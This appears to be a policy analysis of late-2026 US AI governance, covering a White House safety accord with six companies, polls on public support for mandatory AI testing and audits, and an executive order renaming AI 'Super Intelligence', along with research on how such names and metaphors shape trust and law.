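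In December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors up to a month before anyone has settled the standards those auditors may need to check them against.

The public wants outside audits, and the accord could lead to more of them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. For now, companies have promised to meet its deadlines but are not legally required to. Most people want companies to be bound by law. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a May poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory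 safety testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing, which the accord most resembles, and 12% wanted no testing before release.

The accord does not seem to have satisfied the public. Navigator and USC polled people in October, after the signing, and large majorities still wanted more regulation. Many respondents may not have heard of the accord, or may have trusted the companies too little to be reassured by it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

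### Whether the polls measure more than a mood

A sceptic could say that support for "more regulation" just expresses unease about AI. Supporting a rule in a poll takes no effort, and few people know much about the subject. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. People also do less than they say they would. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one.

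Mood clearly explains some of the support, but not all of it. The most pessimistic people in the Annenberg survey were almost twice as likely as the most optimistic to say the government had done too little. Still, more than four in ten of the most optimistic wanted more rules, as did most of the people who told Navigator they love AI.

Support is also fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by about three points, which could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points over the same period, so the survey could detect real changes in opinion. But an average can stay stable even when individuals change their minds, if they do so in opposite directions. On other questions about AI, the correlation between people's first and second answers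 was between 0.55 and 0.66, which suggests that their opinions were fairly firm but not fixed.

People still support specific rules after learning more about the subject. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, tells respondents about AI's benefits and dangers before asking what the government should do. The university reports that 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, compared with 77% in 2024. Such a briefing can still influence the answers, for instance by mentioning attacks on energy grids.

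The polls are good evidence that most Americans would accept mandatory testing and audits, but weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices to get them. Members of Congress would probably have the public's support if they voted for such a law, but they would risk little at the next election by letting it die in committee.

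## Renaming AI: the order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop saying "artificial intelligence". Executive Order 14434 is an unusually open attempt to change how people see AI by changing what officials call it. It is also useful for research because it changed the name but not the legal definition.

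### What the order requires

Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that has tracked the order since it was signed, quotes a stricter clause, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. The order sets no deadline for agencies to switch.

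The order's stated reason for the new name is that it reflects "the transformative capabilities of these technologies" and the opportunities they create (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The White House also argues that today's systems do more than imitate human intelligence. A week earlier, Trump said at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

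Neither reason mentions public fear of AI. But Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley worry that a backlash against AI and data centres will slow the technology. Lawler describes the new label as part of an effort to change how AI is portrayed.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning federal law already gives AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. This covers a program that ranks loan applications as well as the most advanced chatbot. The definition fits the tool framing because people set the goals, but the name suggests something superior to people.

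The name was also already a term of art, according to Croxton (2026) in *'Super Intelligence'*. AI developers typically use "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Meta has long used the word in its branding, yet its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

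### Who says "SI"

By early December, federal officials had mostly complied, but not consistently. The White House website took about a month to change. On 2 October, its menu still read "Lead the World in AI", and AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used the new term. When Inside the Suits checked again on 29 October, the menu read "Lead the World in SI", and AI.gov was titled "SI.gov", with no "AI" in its text. The fact sheet published with the order even called the previous administration's AI policies "SI policies".

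Other agencies mixed the terms. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarises the magazine's findings from early November. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities, and the National Institutes of Health had put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. But the Pentagon had announced a project using the old term a day after the order, and recent press releases from the health department did not use the new one. In December, Giella found a State Department page that called an agreement its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down.

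Companies are free to ignore the order, and many did when they talked to investors. The magazine cites a CNBC analysis of third-quarter earnings calls, which found that only Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk used the new term consistently. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet said "AI". Jensen Huang of Nvidia was keener, and has called data centres "super intelligence factories". He promised "I am going to get good at this" after saying "AI" by mistake at the White House.

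Some politicians refused to adopt the new name. Governor Newsom of California signed an order on 30 September telling state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. In early December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near genuine superintelligence.

Having two terms creates work for people who have to follow AI rules. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, that companies may read "SI" in federal documents while statutes, state laws and their own contracts still use "AI". A firm that sells a chatbot both to a federal agency and to the public in California would have to work out each time whether the two terms cover the same product.

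### Whether the term became a loyalty test

On 8 October Trump warned that the White House would consider anyone who refused the term an "ENEMY", but did not explain what would follow (eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an AFP story). On 27 October he criticised *The Wall Street Journal* for still saying "AI" and promised to ban the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". MIT Technology Review was mainly concerned that the name could become a test of political loyalty. The administration set a precedent when it barred the Associated Press from some White House events after the agency declined to write "Gulf of America".

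The evidence up to early December suggests that companies use "SI" more out of caution than loyalty. Some company representatives told Lawler that they would use the term with the president and federal agencies, and others didn't expect it to spread beyond those settings. A Washington lobbyist similarly told AFP that this "isn't a fight you need to pick". A company that says "SI" to the government and "AI" to its shareholders is humouring a powerful customer. The president's allies did not always use the new term either. Newsmax, a conservative news outlet, kept the old one, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview four days after the order. None of these reports describes a penalty for using the old term, though the Associated Press case gives companies a reason to avoid the risk.

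If people learn "SI" as Trump's word, their opinion of him will partly shape their reaction to it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 25% of voters were satisfied with his approach to AI and 58% were dissatisfied. Party loyalty seems to have affected poll answers about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in the same way.

### What is known about the public's reaction

Before signing the order, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Keeping the old name wasn't an option, so the vote doesn't show whether even his followers wanted to drop it.

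In a YouGov poll taken in the week of the signing, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". People usually like the word they know, so this result may be a poor predictor of how they will feel after hearing the new one for a year.

Both polls measured which name people liked, not whether the name changes their trust in AI or their support for rules. To test that, researchers would need a randomised experiment that calls the same system "AI" for some people and "super intelligence" for others. Because of Trump's role, the experiment would also need to vary whether participants hear who introduced the term. None of the news reports on the renaming mentions such an experiment.

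### What research on terminology predicts

The closest evidence comes from *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, in which Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested whether calling automated decision-making systems by different names, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "computer program", changes how people judge them. In the first of two experiments, 397 people judged the systems' properties. In the second, 622 people evaluated the systems in particular uses. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. The researchers warned that organisations could therefore choose terms strategically.

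Those were all ordinary names for software, and none praised it. Later experiments that changed more than a noun had mixed results. The human-like wording that Hou and colleagues tested had little or no effect on people's views, but the "AI employee" label led managers to miss more errors.

"Super" could make people see AI as both more competent and more threatening, because both judgments depend on how much a system can do. The word indicates that a system is powerful but not whose side it is on. Suppose the woman with the headache reads in a government leaflet that her chatbot is a form of super intelligence. She may accept its advice on tablets more readily, since the name suggests that it knows more than her doctor. She may also worry more about her job, or about what a hostile country could do with such a machine.

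In the survey of 12,000 metaphors, warmth predicted trust about as strongly as competence did, and "super" doesn't make AI seem warmer. If the survey's link between competence and trust were causal, a name that raised perceived competence by a tenth of its range would raise trust by only about 0.12 points on a five-point scale. The name could cancel that gain if it also made AI seem more threatening.

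Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told AFP that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" seems "far more worrisome". He called it wishful thinking to expect the rebrand to turn public sentiment around. This is an expert's guess, but the research gives no reason to expect the name to calm people.

Even if the name frightens people, it will probably change their policy views only slightly. Stories that described Corion as autonomous never clearly changed support for bans, and the single adjective "Super" is a weaker treatment than a story. The October polls on regulation are a poor test of the name's effect, because most respondents had probably heard it only a few times and pollsters still asked about "AI".

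The name may affect reliance more inside the government, since the "AI employee" label mattered most where it matched how a company already worked. Federal staff now read "SI" in memos and tenders and on websites. If the name leads people to check a system's output less, it is more likely to affect a benefits officer who sees it every day than a voter who hears it on the news.

### How metaphors enter law and policy

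A name can also affect policy without changing public opinion if it changes how officials, scientists and judges think about a technology. Matthijs Maas's review of AI metaphors, *AI is Like…*, identifies five stages at which this can happen.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Innovation | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
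| Research on a technology's effects | Comparing software code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society |
| The regulatory agenda | The definition of "AI" affects which figures people use to judge which country is ahead |
| Policymaking | Calling AI a "product" makes product safety law seem a natural fit, though it may miss risks that arise during development |
| Legislation and courts | In copyright cases, plaintiffs called image generators "collage tools", and others compared them to an art inspector |

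The copyright example shows that views on infringement can depend on the comparison used. If an image generator is a collage tool, its maker has stored and reused copies of other people's pictures. Comparing training to an inspector taking every possible measurement of a painting implies that the maker keeps only measurements, so training may not infringe copyright at all. Critics of the collage comparison say it is technically inaccurate because the models do not store compressed copies of the pictures they learn from.

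Maas cautions that metaphors do not control policy, and he cites the experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus as a reminder of their limits. He adds that a metaphor in a sense can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. He also notes that writing a precise definition into law does not remove the problem, because the definition still decides what the law covers.

Vague terms can also help people agree without settling what they mean. Maas's example is "ethical AI", which lets groups with different aims support the same programme. "Super intelligence" can now have the opposite effect, making people appear to disagree when they may mean different things. In November Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and a month later Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. Sanders's ban would cover loan software and spam filters under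 the order's definition, while Trump would be endorsing machines that surpass people at everything under the older one. This makes the clearest word for such machines less useful to campaigners who fear them, whether or not the White House intended it.

Much of the evidence in Maas's review is historical, and he often reports it as other scholars' arguments. Electric cars might have kept their engineers whatever they were called. When a metaphor and a policy appear together, people who already wanted the policy may have chosen the metaphor.

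### Whether names steer policy or follow it

The American government's main positions on AI were in place before the new name. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June executive order that already treated AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Trump's UN speech floating the new name also "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. Nothing in this sequence suggests the new name produced the policy. Newsom's refusal also fits existing interests, since California has passed its own AI rules and gains nothing from a federal rebrand.

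The old name served a purpose too. John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and AFP describes the term as deliberately abstract, to bring together mathematicians, psychologists and engineers. Many scientists disliked it. In 1969 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, thought it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

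But a name chosen for political reasons can still have effects once it enters a statute. When the sponsors of the GUARD Act replaced "chatbots" with "companions", they also narrowed the set of products that needed age checks, because the new word came with a new definition. Trump's order has so far changed only the word.

That could change, because the order also required Kratsios to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November, along with possible changes to the existing definition of AI. If Congress only swapped the terms, the law would cover the same systems as before. If it reserved the new term for systems that outperform people, the program that ranks loan applications could fall outside any rule that used the term, and banks would have a reason to lobby for that version. Wiley expects the changes to affect laws on research funding and technical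 standards as well. Only Congress can put the proposal into law, and Lieu's guarantee suggests that at least some members will resist even the name.
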